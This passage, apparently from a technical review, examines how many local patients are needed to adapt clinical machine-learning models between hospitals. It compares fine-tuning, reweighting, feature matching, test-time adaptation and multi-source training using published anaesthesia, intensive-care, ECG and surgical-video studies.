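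In *Development and Validation of an Arterial Pressure-Based Cardiac Output Algorithm*, Yang, Jung and colleagues (2021) first trained a network on 1,572 operations in Seoul to reproduce the stroke volume estimates of a commercial arterial-pressure monitor. They then reset its final layers to random weights and continued training with catheter measurements from 245 heart operations and 141 liver transplants. On 99 later operations, the average error was 14.5 ml per beat. In the 56 of these that also used the commercial monitor, the network's error was 16.5 ml and the monitor's was 18.3 ml. Training on catheter measurements therefore probably taught the network something that the monitor's formula lacks.

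The advantage is less certain than the reported p-value below 0.001 suggests, because the test treats 158,725 short samples from 56 patients as independent. Fine-tuning on 386 patients also did not remove the differences in error between types of surgery. The network underestimated stroke volume by 9.0 ml on average in liver transplants, where stroke volume is usually high, and overestimated it by 2.3 ml in heart surgery, where it is usually low. Yang and colleagues suggest that the pressure wave and basic facts like age and weight may not contain enough information to correct this. If so, more patients of the same kind would not help. The study did not include a network trained on the 386 patients alone, so its results don't show how much the first stage of training reduced the number of catheter patients needed.

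### Fifty gallbladder videos, or two hundred

The clearest learning curve for a surgical model comes from an early study by Bar and colleagues, who had 1,243 videos of gallbladder surgery, 1,002 of them from one medical centre. They trained a model on 95 videos from the other centres. It correctly labelled 89.6% of the seconds in new videos from those centres, but only 79.2% in 192 videos from the large centre. They then fine-tuned it on 5 to 200 of the large centre's videos. Accuracy reached 88% with 50 videos and 90% with 200, so the first 50 produced about four-fifths of the improvement.

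Without a surgical model to start from, training on 50 videos gave an accuracy of about 80%, and accuracy passed 90% only with several hundred videos. Starting from a surgical model therefore added roughly 8 percentage points at 50 videos. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models trained from scratch learned from a mixture of centres, and only 192 of their 311 test videos came from the large centre.

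Some of the improvement may come from having more training videos, whichever hospital they are from. Bar and colleagues point out that they would expect about 79% from any model trained on fewer than 100 videos, so 50 extra videos from elsewhere might also have helped. But the small training set can't fully explain the 79%, since the same model reached 89.6% at the centres it was trained on, unless operations there were much easier to label. The large centre's videos were also unusually varied, spanning decades, many surgeons and several recording systems, so a hospital with one type of camera and a few surgeons might need fewer than 50.

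Later work has reduced the number of labelled images more clearly than the number of patients. Kamtam, Shrager and colleagues (2025), in *SurgiSAM2*, fine-tuned a general-purpose network to outline organs in surgical images. With 50 labelled images per type of tissue, it did almost as well as with 400. The training and test images came from the same five datasets. The largest has 8,080 images from only 17 patients, so 50 images could come from a handful of people. A user also has to mark points on each organ before the network can outline it. The result can help a hospital that wants to label images faster, but it doesn't show how many patients a new centre would need, and neither do Park and colleagues' results with one to five labelled videos.

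### When local training catches up in intensive care

Intensive care has far larger datasets, so researchers can extend the curves to many more patients. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) combined open datasets from the United States, Europe and China in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*. They trained networks on every dataset except HiRID, which comes from Bern, then fine-tuned them on growing numbers of Bern admissions. They also trained networks from scratch on the same admissions.

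With up to tens of thousands of admissions to train on, the pretrained networks did better than those trained from scratch. The ends of the curves show why networks trained from scratch take so long to catch up. The table gives the AUROC in Bern for a GRU, a type of network for time series.

| Outcome to predict | Direct transfer | Trained on Bern only | Trained on all datasets, including Bern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
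| Severe deterioration within 24 hours | 0.919 | 0.946 | 0.943 |
| Circulatory failure within 8 hours | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Respiratory failure within 24 hours | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.780 |
| Kidney failure within 48 hours | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.936 |

For kidney failure, a network trained on all the Bern data did no better than one trained on none of it. The Bern dataset, HiRID, has about 33,600 usable admissions, which means that few hospitals could do better by training from scratch. For severe deterioration, local training gained 0.027 over direct transfer and must have overtaken it with far fewer admissions. The number of patients needed therefore depends on the outcome being predicted, even at one hospital.

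Burger and colleagues conclude that small and medium-sized studies should normally start from public data. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) supports this with a different network. Fine-tuning on 30% of a new dataset's patients worked better than training from scratch on all of them, except on eICU, which is much larger than the other datasets.

These results may overstate how much pretraining on VitalDB would help. Burger and colleagues pretrained on more than 300,000 intensive-care stays from many hospitals, about 50 times the number of operations in VitalDB. A network pretrained at only one hospital is less useful at another, so a network trained only on local patients could match it with far fewer patients than these results suggest.

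The team fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer, but their discussion doesn't say how many patients are needed before the better choice changes. In other experiments, updating all layers worked best for Vasta and colleagues, who had only 25 patients, while retraining the last layer worked best for Peng and colleagues, who had far more data. One would expect the reverse, because the last layer has few weights to learn from a small group of patients, while a larger group allows the whole network to improve its features too. A plausible reason is that Peng and colleagues' Boston networks had already learned intensive-care tasks at the same hospital, so their features needed little change, whereas Vasta and colleagues' networks faced a new task. How well the old features suit the new task may matter as much as the number of patients.

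### Heart recordings, from 1 patient to 242

Huerta and colleagues succeeded with the fewest patients when they fine-tuned their network for judging the quality of heart recordings to work on a new device. They repeated each experiment with ten random selections of patients.

| Local patients | Clean segments recognised | Noisy segments recognised | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 56.6% | 96.1% | 71.5% |
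| 1 | 88.2% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 76.9% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 79.8% | 87.6% |
| 15 | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| 20 | 88.8% | 82.6% | 86.6% |
| 25 | 58.5% | 39.5% | 49.2% |

One patient supplied on average only five or six five-second segments, so the network can't have learned much about heart recordings from them. Much of the gain looks like a shift in the decision threshold. The original network rejected too many clean segments because their shape was unfamiliar. After fine-tuning, it accepted more of them, along with more noise. Because 62% of the segments were clean, this change alone raises the accuracy. The average of the recognition rates for clean and noisy segments rose by 8 points, while accuracy rose by 14. Moving the threshold by hand might have achieved part of this gain without retraining.

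Performance barely changes when fine-tuning on anywhere from 1 to 20 local patients. With one patient, results varied by about 5 points depending on which patient was used, which is more than the difference between using 1 patient and 10. Huerta and colleagues name ten as the best number, but their data don't reliably distinguish it from 5, 15 or 20. The sharp drop in performance at 25 patients probably reflects the training settings rather than a real limit.

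Adapting a model on a much larger group of patients helped with a harder problem. *Integrating Deep PPG Representations and Digital Biomarkers for Aortic Stenosis Detection* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes models that detect a severely narrowed heart valve from a fingertip sensor's pulse wave, age, sex and blood pressure. The best model from Boston had an AUROC of 0.716 on 964 patients in Hong Kong. After adaptation on 242 other Hong Kong patients, it reached 0.813 on the same 964. Models developed only in Hong Kong, with about 970 training patients, reached 0.818.

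The study didn't train a model on the 242 local patients alone, so it is unclear whether the Boston data replaced the other three-quarters of the local patients. Part of the model was also a network pretrained on other pulse recordings, so training on the 242 patients might have worked fairly well even without the Boston data.

Only about 15 of the 242 patients had the disease, which was enough to improve the ranking but apparently not to set a reliable alarm threshold. Wang and colleagues chose thresholds that would raise no alarm for at least 60% of the training patients without the disease. At these thresholds, the share of sick patients detected in Hong Kong fell from 97% before adaptation to 74% after it. The Boston threshold had probably raised alarms for most healthy patients too, so the adapted model is not necessarily worse. The fall was more worrying in a version that used only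 the pulse wave, whose detection rate dropped from 90% to 12% even though its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.745. A hospital may need more patients to choose the threshold than to fine-tune the model.

Fine-tuning failed for the heart-sound network of Giordano and colleagues. Direct transfer to a second hospital gave an AUROC of 0.66, and fine-tuning on that hospital's patients lowered it to 0.50, or 0.48 according to the abstract. The abstract also reports a fall in AUROC from 0.89 to 0.48, but this 0.48 is for the network trained only at the second hospital and doesn't measure the effect of transfer.

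The cohort of 93 patients, 27 of them ill, was larger than many in anaesthesia, but only 20 of the labels came from a catheter measurement, and the rest came from ultrasound. The team froze the feature layers and retrained the final layers from random weights. This replaced the first hospital's decision rule, the part that had worked, with one learned from unreliable labels. Slightly adjusting the original final layers would have been a fairer test of fine-tuning.

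The size of the failure is uncertain. With 27 ill and 66 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.66 has a 95% interval of about ±0.13. The team also tested the fine-tuned network by leaving out one patient at a time, which slightly favours direct transfer in the comparison. Whenever they left out an ill patient, the training group had a smaller share of ill patients, so the network tended to predict a slightly lower risk for that patient, who should have ranked high. This bias can push the AUROC below 0.5 even for a network that has learned nothing.

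### Why no single number holds

A simple formula shows how the causes combine. Correcting a constant bias b pays when the number of patients exceeds s²/b², where s is the standard deviation of the patients' own mean errors. For an update with p adjustable numbers, ordinary linear regression suggests a similar rule. Fitting p numbers to n patients adds an expected squared error of about p × s²/n. If the update can remove a systematic error of typical size g, it pays when

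n > p × s² / g²

If the bias is 2 BIS points and the standard deviation is 4, as in the earlier example, fitting an offset and a slope requires more than 8 patients, twice as many as fitting an offset alone. Fitting the 385 numbers in the last layer of Kavuncu and colleagues' network would require 1,540 patients.

Real networks need far fewer patients than this, because a low learning rate and early stopping keep most weights close to their old values. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can change during fine-tuning. In *AutoAdapt* (2026), for example, low-rank updates adjust 197,121 parameters and full fine-tuning adjusts 26.8 million, but full fine-tuning does not need 136 times as many patients. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of patients needed changes than for calculating it.

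Repairing a large gap takes fewer local patients than repairing a small one. If g falls by half, the required number of patients quadruples. This may be why the first local patient helped so much in the heart-recording study, where the unmodified network missed nearly half of the clean segments. A BIS network that has lost only 1.4 points can gain less from fine-tuning, which could also degrade its performance more.

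How the local data differ from the source data determines how many of the model's parameters have to change. A constant gain error affects every patient in the same way, so data from a few patients are enough to detect it. If local surgeons perform steps that are missing from the source videos, the model needs several examples of each step, from surgeons with different habits. If a liver biopsy occurs in 5% of gallbladder operations, as it did in Bern, 50 random videos will contain two or three on average.

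Noisy labels increase s in the formula. If they double it, the hospital needs four times as many patients. Adding patients helps with random label errors but not with systematic ones, such as those from a badly placed pressure sensor.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the number of events matters as well as the number of patients. To include 50 patients with an event, a hospital's adaptation group needs little more than 50 patients if nearly all of them have one, but about 830 if 6% do, as with severe valve disease among the Hong Kong patients. Peng and colleagues argue that the sample size depends on the outcome's frequency, the strength of the signal and the complexity of the model, and that no fixed number of events per parameter works in every case.

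A hospital can instead measure how its own error changes with the first few patients. With 24 labelled patients, it could set 9 aside for testing and fine-tune on 5, 10 and then all 15 of the others, repeating this with several random divisions. Suppose the average error is 4.7 BIS points without fine-tuning, then 4.3, 4.1 and 4.0 as patients are added. Labelling another 15 patients would probably improve the model little. If the error is still falling steadily at 15 patients, more labels are worth the effort. If it is rising, the hospital should check its labels and training settings before labelling more patients.

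## What can be done without local labels, or with several hospitals?

A hospital with no labelled patients cannot fine-tune a model, but it may have many unlabelled recordings, such as the Paris EEG without a depth index that Perdereau and colleagues used. Researchers have used such recordings to give some source patients more weight in training, or to make a network's internal features similar at both hospitals. For outcomes that the monitor records automatically, such as hypotension, they have also updated the model during the operation. Training on several hospitals at once requires no data from the new hospital.

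### Reweighting the source patients

In ordinary training, every source case has the same influence. Reweighting multiplies the error on each case x by

w(x) = P_local(x) / P_source(x)

so that cases common at the local hospital but rare in the source dataset count more. In the earlier age example, half of the source patients were 60 or older, compared with 80% of the local patients. An older source patient then gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and a younger one 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which gives the source dataset the local age mix. The price is a smaller effective sample. For 1,000 source patients it is

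(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (500 × 1.6² + 500 × 0.4²) ≈ 735

The method suits covariate shift only, as the formula for the weighted error shows:

Σ w(x) × P_source(x) × P_source(y|x) × error(x, y) = Σ P_local(x) × P_source(y|x) × error(x, y)

Weighting the source cases makes their inputs match the local distribution, but their labels still follow the source hospital's P(y|x). The weighted source error therefore equals the local error only if P(y|x) is the same at both hospitals. Even then, weighting helps little if the network already estimates BIS well in both age groups.

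Researchers can't count how often each possible minute of EEG occurs, so they train a classifier to distinguish source recordings from local ones. If they train it on equal numbers of both and it gives a source recording a probability p of being local, that recording's weight is p / (1 − p). A source recording with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25.

Jia used such a classifier within VitalDB to set safety margins rather than to retrain the model. Weights limited to between 0.2 and 10 made the patients used for setting the margins resemble the patients of interest. For the next half-minute, the system gives an upper limit for the share of flat EEG and a lower limit for blood pressure. The true value should fall outside a limit no more than 5% of the time, and across 70 combinations of conditions under intravenous anaesthesia, the rate never exceeded 4.38%. But all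 these patients came from the same hospital and had the same monitors.

The classifier used to calculate the weights can distinguish between hospitals too well. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an ECG, and it was right 97% of the time. If a classifier can recognise the local amplifier, nearly every source recording gets a weight close to zero, which leaves very few source patients to represent the local ones. Calculating the weights from a few clinical facts, such as age and type of operation, avoids this problem but corrects only for differences in those facts.

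### Blood pressure from the pulse wave

Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, tested a related method on networks that estimate blood pressure from the pulse wave of a fingertip light sensor. They trained on PulseDB, which combines recordings from VitalDB and the Boston intensive-care collection MIMIC-III. Their weights depend on the label y, here the blood pressure, instead of the input:

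w(y) = max(1, P_local(y) / P_source(y))

This is a correction for label shift. It needs a histogram of local blood pressures, but the readings don't have to be matched to pulse recordings. A pressure range that is twice as common locally counts double, but the correction is incomplete because no weight can fall below 1, so a range that is half as common locally still counts in full.

The table gives the average error in systolic pressure for a network trained on VitalDB with a patient-level split. The network's error was 12.7 mmHg on unseen VitalDB patients. The local-training figures for the last four datasets come from an earlier benchmark with a similar network.

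| Test data | VitalDB network | With weighting | Network trained on the same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III, intensive care | 20.3 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Sensors, intensive care | 18.5 | 20.1 | 17.5 |
| UCI, intensive care | 25.1 | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| PPGBP, cardiovascular patients | 18.7 | 21.8 | 13.6 |
| BCG, mostly healthy people | 10.1 | 10.7 | 12.2 |

On MIMIC-III, weighting closed a little under half of the gap to local training, but it increased the error on three of the other four datasets. Moulaeifard and colleagues report a much better average, with weighting lowering the systolic error by 3.4 mmHg over nine training sets and the last four datasets in the table. Nearly all of this came from networks trained on MIMIC-III alone, whose error fell by 10.4 mmHg on average from a very high starting level. The error fell by 1.3 mmHg for networks trained on VitalDB and rose by 1.6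 mmHg for those trained on both sources. The average diastolic improvement, also 3.4 mmHg, is even less informative because 72% of it comes from a single result, where the error dropped from 103 to 14 mmHg.

The VitalDB network had learned little from the pulse wave. Always guessing the median pressure would have given an error of 14.9 mmHg in VitalDB, only 2.2 more than the network's. The network's predictions probably stay close to the VitalDB average of 116 mmHg, which makes them too low in a dataset like Sensors, where the average is 134. This would fit the finding that errors were larger where the pressure distribution differed more from VitalDB's. If a wrong average is the main problem, an offset learned from a few local cuff readings would be a simpler remedy.

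### Making the features look alike

Distribution matching leaves the source patients' weights alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_pred + λ × d(source features, local features)

L_pred is the prediction error on labelled source data, d measures how far apart the network's features are at the two hospitals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating d doesn't require labels, so the local recordings can be unlabelled. The method assumes that once the features have the same distribution, the same features imply the same outcome at both hospitals.

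*A Deep Learning Framework for Anesthesia Depth Prediction from Drug Infusion History* applies this idea to networks that estimate BIS from propofol and remifentanil doses. It matches different periods of the training recordings, though, and not two hospitals. An algorithm first divides the recordings into five periods that differ as much as possible. A recurrent network then processes 120 steps of ten seconds each and updates a set of numbers, its hidden state h, at every step. For two periods i and j, the penalty adds up the distances between their hidden states:

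L_match(i, j) = Σₜ αₜ × d(hᵢₜ, hⱼₜ)

A small extra network calculates the factors αₜ, which determine how much each step t counts. The full loss is the prediction error plus 0.05 times the average penalty over all pairs of periods. The final model also learns to imitate the features of a second network that receives recent BIS values as an extra input.

On 76 VitalDB patients, the RMSE fell from 10.2 BIS points for the baseline to 9.7 with matching and 9.4 with both techniques. The team also studied 44 patients at its own hospital, monitored with Narcotrend. It trained new networks on 24 of them and tested on the other 20, where the RMSE fell from 13.3 to 10.4. These networks were not trained on VitalDB, so the result does not measure transfer. It also does not show how much of the local improvement came from matching.

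The number of local patients and the spread of their depth values are the same as in He and colleagues' study of drug doses, so the two papers probably describe the same cohort. If so, the change from BIS to Narcotrend may explain some of the accuracy that He and colleagues' network lost in China.

Research on emotion recognition provides better evidence on adaptation between datasets. *Towards Practical Emotion Recognition* (2025) transferred EEG networks between two public datasets, SEED and DEAP, and compared adaptation without labels to training with all of the new dataset's labels.

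| Method | Accuracy, SEED to DEAP | Accuracy, DEAP to SEED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 48.7% | 54.2% |
| Adaptation without labels | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| All labels of the new collection | 65.1% | 70.9% |

Adaptation without labels closed 63% of the gap in one direction and 70% in the other. Gains are not always this large. AIMLab, a laboratory that studies physiological recordings, describes a method called DUDE, which aligns features using unlabelled data from the new setting. In one test, chance-corrected agreement with the labels rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. The laboratory suggests that the covariate shift assumption may have held less well in that test.

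Matching can do harm if the outcome is more common at one hospital. Suppose 30% of the source windows and 60% of the local windows show deep anaesthesia. If matching succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do the network's predictions. A network that correctly labels 30% of the source windows "deep" will also label 30% of the local windows "deep", so at least 30% of its local predictions will be wrong. This could realistically happen with a cohort as deeply anaesthetised as the Taiwanese patients.

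### Updating the model during the operation

Test-time adaptation updates the model during surgery, using the current patient's data. It is well suited to blood-pressure forecasting because the monitor measures the actual pressure within minutes, and these measurements serve as labels.

A patient's own recording seldom contains enough hypotension to learn from, however. In VitalDB, two-thirds of patients are hypotensive in less than 10% of their samples. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, therefore add similar episodes from earlier patients:

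1. Cut the recordings of earlier patients into short segments and store them in a case bank, with hypotensive and other segments kept apart.
2. During the operation, take the current patient's recent history and find the group of stored segments whose curves have the most similar shape.
3. Within that group, select the three most similar segments, using a distance that allows one curve to run slightly faster or slower than the other.
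4. Add small random changes to the selected segments and combine them with the patient's own history.
5. Update the model on this mixture, with two tasks: forecasting pressures that are already known and filling in parts of the signal that the software has hidden.
6. Forecast the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes and calculate the risk of hypotension from the forecast.

Only the input, output and normalisation layers change, which hold 1 to 5% of the weights. One pass over the data takes 2 to 7 seconds on powerful graphics processors, so the method is fast enough to use during surgery.

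Li and colleagues tested it with two general-purpose forecasting models, TimesFM with 477 million weights and UniTS with about 1 million. They fine-tuned on data from the VitalDB training patients, which covered about 1,500 operations with a reading every 2 seconds. The table gives F1 scores for hypotension, averaged over the three forecast lengths.

| Model and test data | Unchanged | Test-time adaptation | Fine-tuning | Both |
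| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM, VitalDB | 62.4 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| UniTS, VitalDB | 49.7 | 54.5 | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| TimesFM, local hospital | 70.2 | 71.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| UniTS, local hospital | 56.1 | 63.8 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fine-tuning improved the small model by about 15 points on VitalDB, while test-time adaptation improved it by only 5. The large model was already fairly good, and the two methods improved it by almost the same amount. Using test-time adaptation after fine-tuning added about one point or less.

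The local test covered 130 operations. After adaptation, UniTS detected 53% of the hypotensive cases, up from 44%, with no loss of precision. When the team updated it on random segments from other patients instead, the F1 score stayed at 56.2, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The random update also left out the patient's own history, which may have contributed as much to the gain as the similar cases did. In VitalDB, replacing similar cases with random ones from the bank lowered the F1 score of TimesFM only from 64.9 to 64.5.

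Neither model had trained on VitalDB before the local test, so the result does not measure transfer from Seoul. The case bank also held recordings of 910 other operations from the local hospital. A hospital with that many recordings could fine-tune on them directly, and the VitalDB results suggest this would help a small model more. Li and colleagues did not make that comparison. They note that the method may fail for a patient who is unlike anyone in the case bank.

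### Training on several hospitals

A network trained at one hospital can rely on quirks of that hospital's equipment or patients. If the training data come from several hospitals, a quirk that helps at one is useless or misleading at the others, so training favours features that work at all of them. This approach assumes that the new hospital differs from the training hospitals in roughly the ways they differ from each other.

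*A multi-source domain fine-tuning framework for deep generalization performance* (Zvuloni, Gagliardi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Networks trained on one large dataset were fine-tuned on a growing number of smaller ones, then tested on datasets not used in training. The study used 14 collections of ECG and sleep EEG, with more than 2.4 million ECGs and 110,000 hours of EEG, for four tasks: estimating age, identifying sex, detecting an irregular heart rhythm and scoring sleep stages. Fine-tuning on several datasets beat the single-source network in 23 of 24 experiments, by up to 35%. Features from different datasets also moved closer together, although the loss did not penalize distance between them.

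Zvuloni and colleagues conclude that variety in the data matters more than quantity. Each added dataset increased both, but the added datasets were small compared with the first, which supports their view.

Training on several datasets has also helped in sleep research. *SleepPPG-Net2* (2024) describes a network that scores sleep from the pulse wave. Training on several sources improved its agreement with human scoring on outside data by up to 19% over earlier models. *SLEEPYLAND* reports that adding six training datasets improved results on five of seven outside datasets but slightly worsened them on the original ones. A network trained on a single source failed completely on data from other sources.

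Adding data from a second hospital can also make a model less accurate. In the PulseDB study, adding the Boston intensive-care patients to the VitalDB training data raised the average error in systolic blood pressure on the four outside datasets from 18.1 to 21.5 mmHg. With only two sources, one poorly suited dataset makes up half of the training data.

Researchers can also combine several sources with distribution matching. Bektanov (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification*, trained a second network to predict each recording's source from the first network's features, while training the first to make that prediction harder. With five ECG sources, this modestly improved results on an unseen source in several cases, but another method, MixStyle, did not help. Bektanov also warns that validation patients from the training hospitals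 may be a poor guide for choosing settings, because none of them come from the unseen hospital. Leave-source-out cross-validation would address this.

Zvuloni and colleagues' 35% improvement is not directly comparable with the gains from local fine-tuning, because it is the largest relative improvement and the summary of their study includes no model fine-tuned at the new hospital. Two studies from Bern allow a rougher comparison. Local fine-tuning raised the F1 score of Fiorillo and colleagues' sleep network by about 5 points, even though the network had already been trained on many public datasets. In intensive care, Burger and colleagues' networks, trained on data from many other hospitals, had AUROCs at most 0.027 below those of networks trained in Bern. Data from many hospitals can therefore replace much of the local training, and nearly all of it for some outcomes.

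Anaesthesia has too few open datasets to repeat this. Even for vital signs, a group that trained on data from both centres in *VitalBench*, Seoul and Irvine, would need a third hospital for testing.

### When the same recording leads to a different outcome

Suppose two hospitals record the same pressure curves equally often, but a certain fall in pressure is followed by hypotension in 60% of cases at the source hospital and only 20% at the local one, where staff treat earlier. Neither reweighting nor feature matching can correct this pure concept shift. Every weight P_local(x) / P_source(x) equals 1, and the matching penalty is zero because the features already match, so the model still predicts 60% for local patients.

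Weighting by label, as in the PulseDB study, would account for hypotension being less common at the local hospital. But it would reduce the predicted risk for every kind of curve, including those where staff at both hospitals act alike.

Training on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals gives a prediction of 40%, which is too low for the source hospital, where 60% of similar cases end in hypotension, and too high for the local one, where 20% do. The model can do better only if the inputs show the difference in treatment, for example through a record of the drugs given. The effect of test-time adaptation depends on which hospital the case bank comes from. Similar cases from the source hospital would add no new information, while a local bank would pull the prediction towards 20% because it contains local outcomes.

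Concept shift caused by equipment is sometimes easier to repair, because it also changes the inputs. If the local amplifier enlarges every brain wave by 20%, matching the features can cancel the extra gain without labels, provided the patients are otherwise similar. Reweighting would not work, because it would favour source patients whose brain waves really were stronger, and their BIS values would be wrong for the local recordings.

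Changing the monitor from BIS to Narcotrend would not alter the unlabelled recordings if the EEG comes from the same amplifier. The hospital therefore could not detect or correct the resulting error without recording some depth values of its own.
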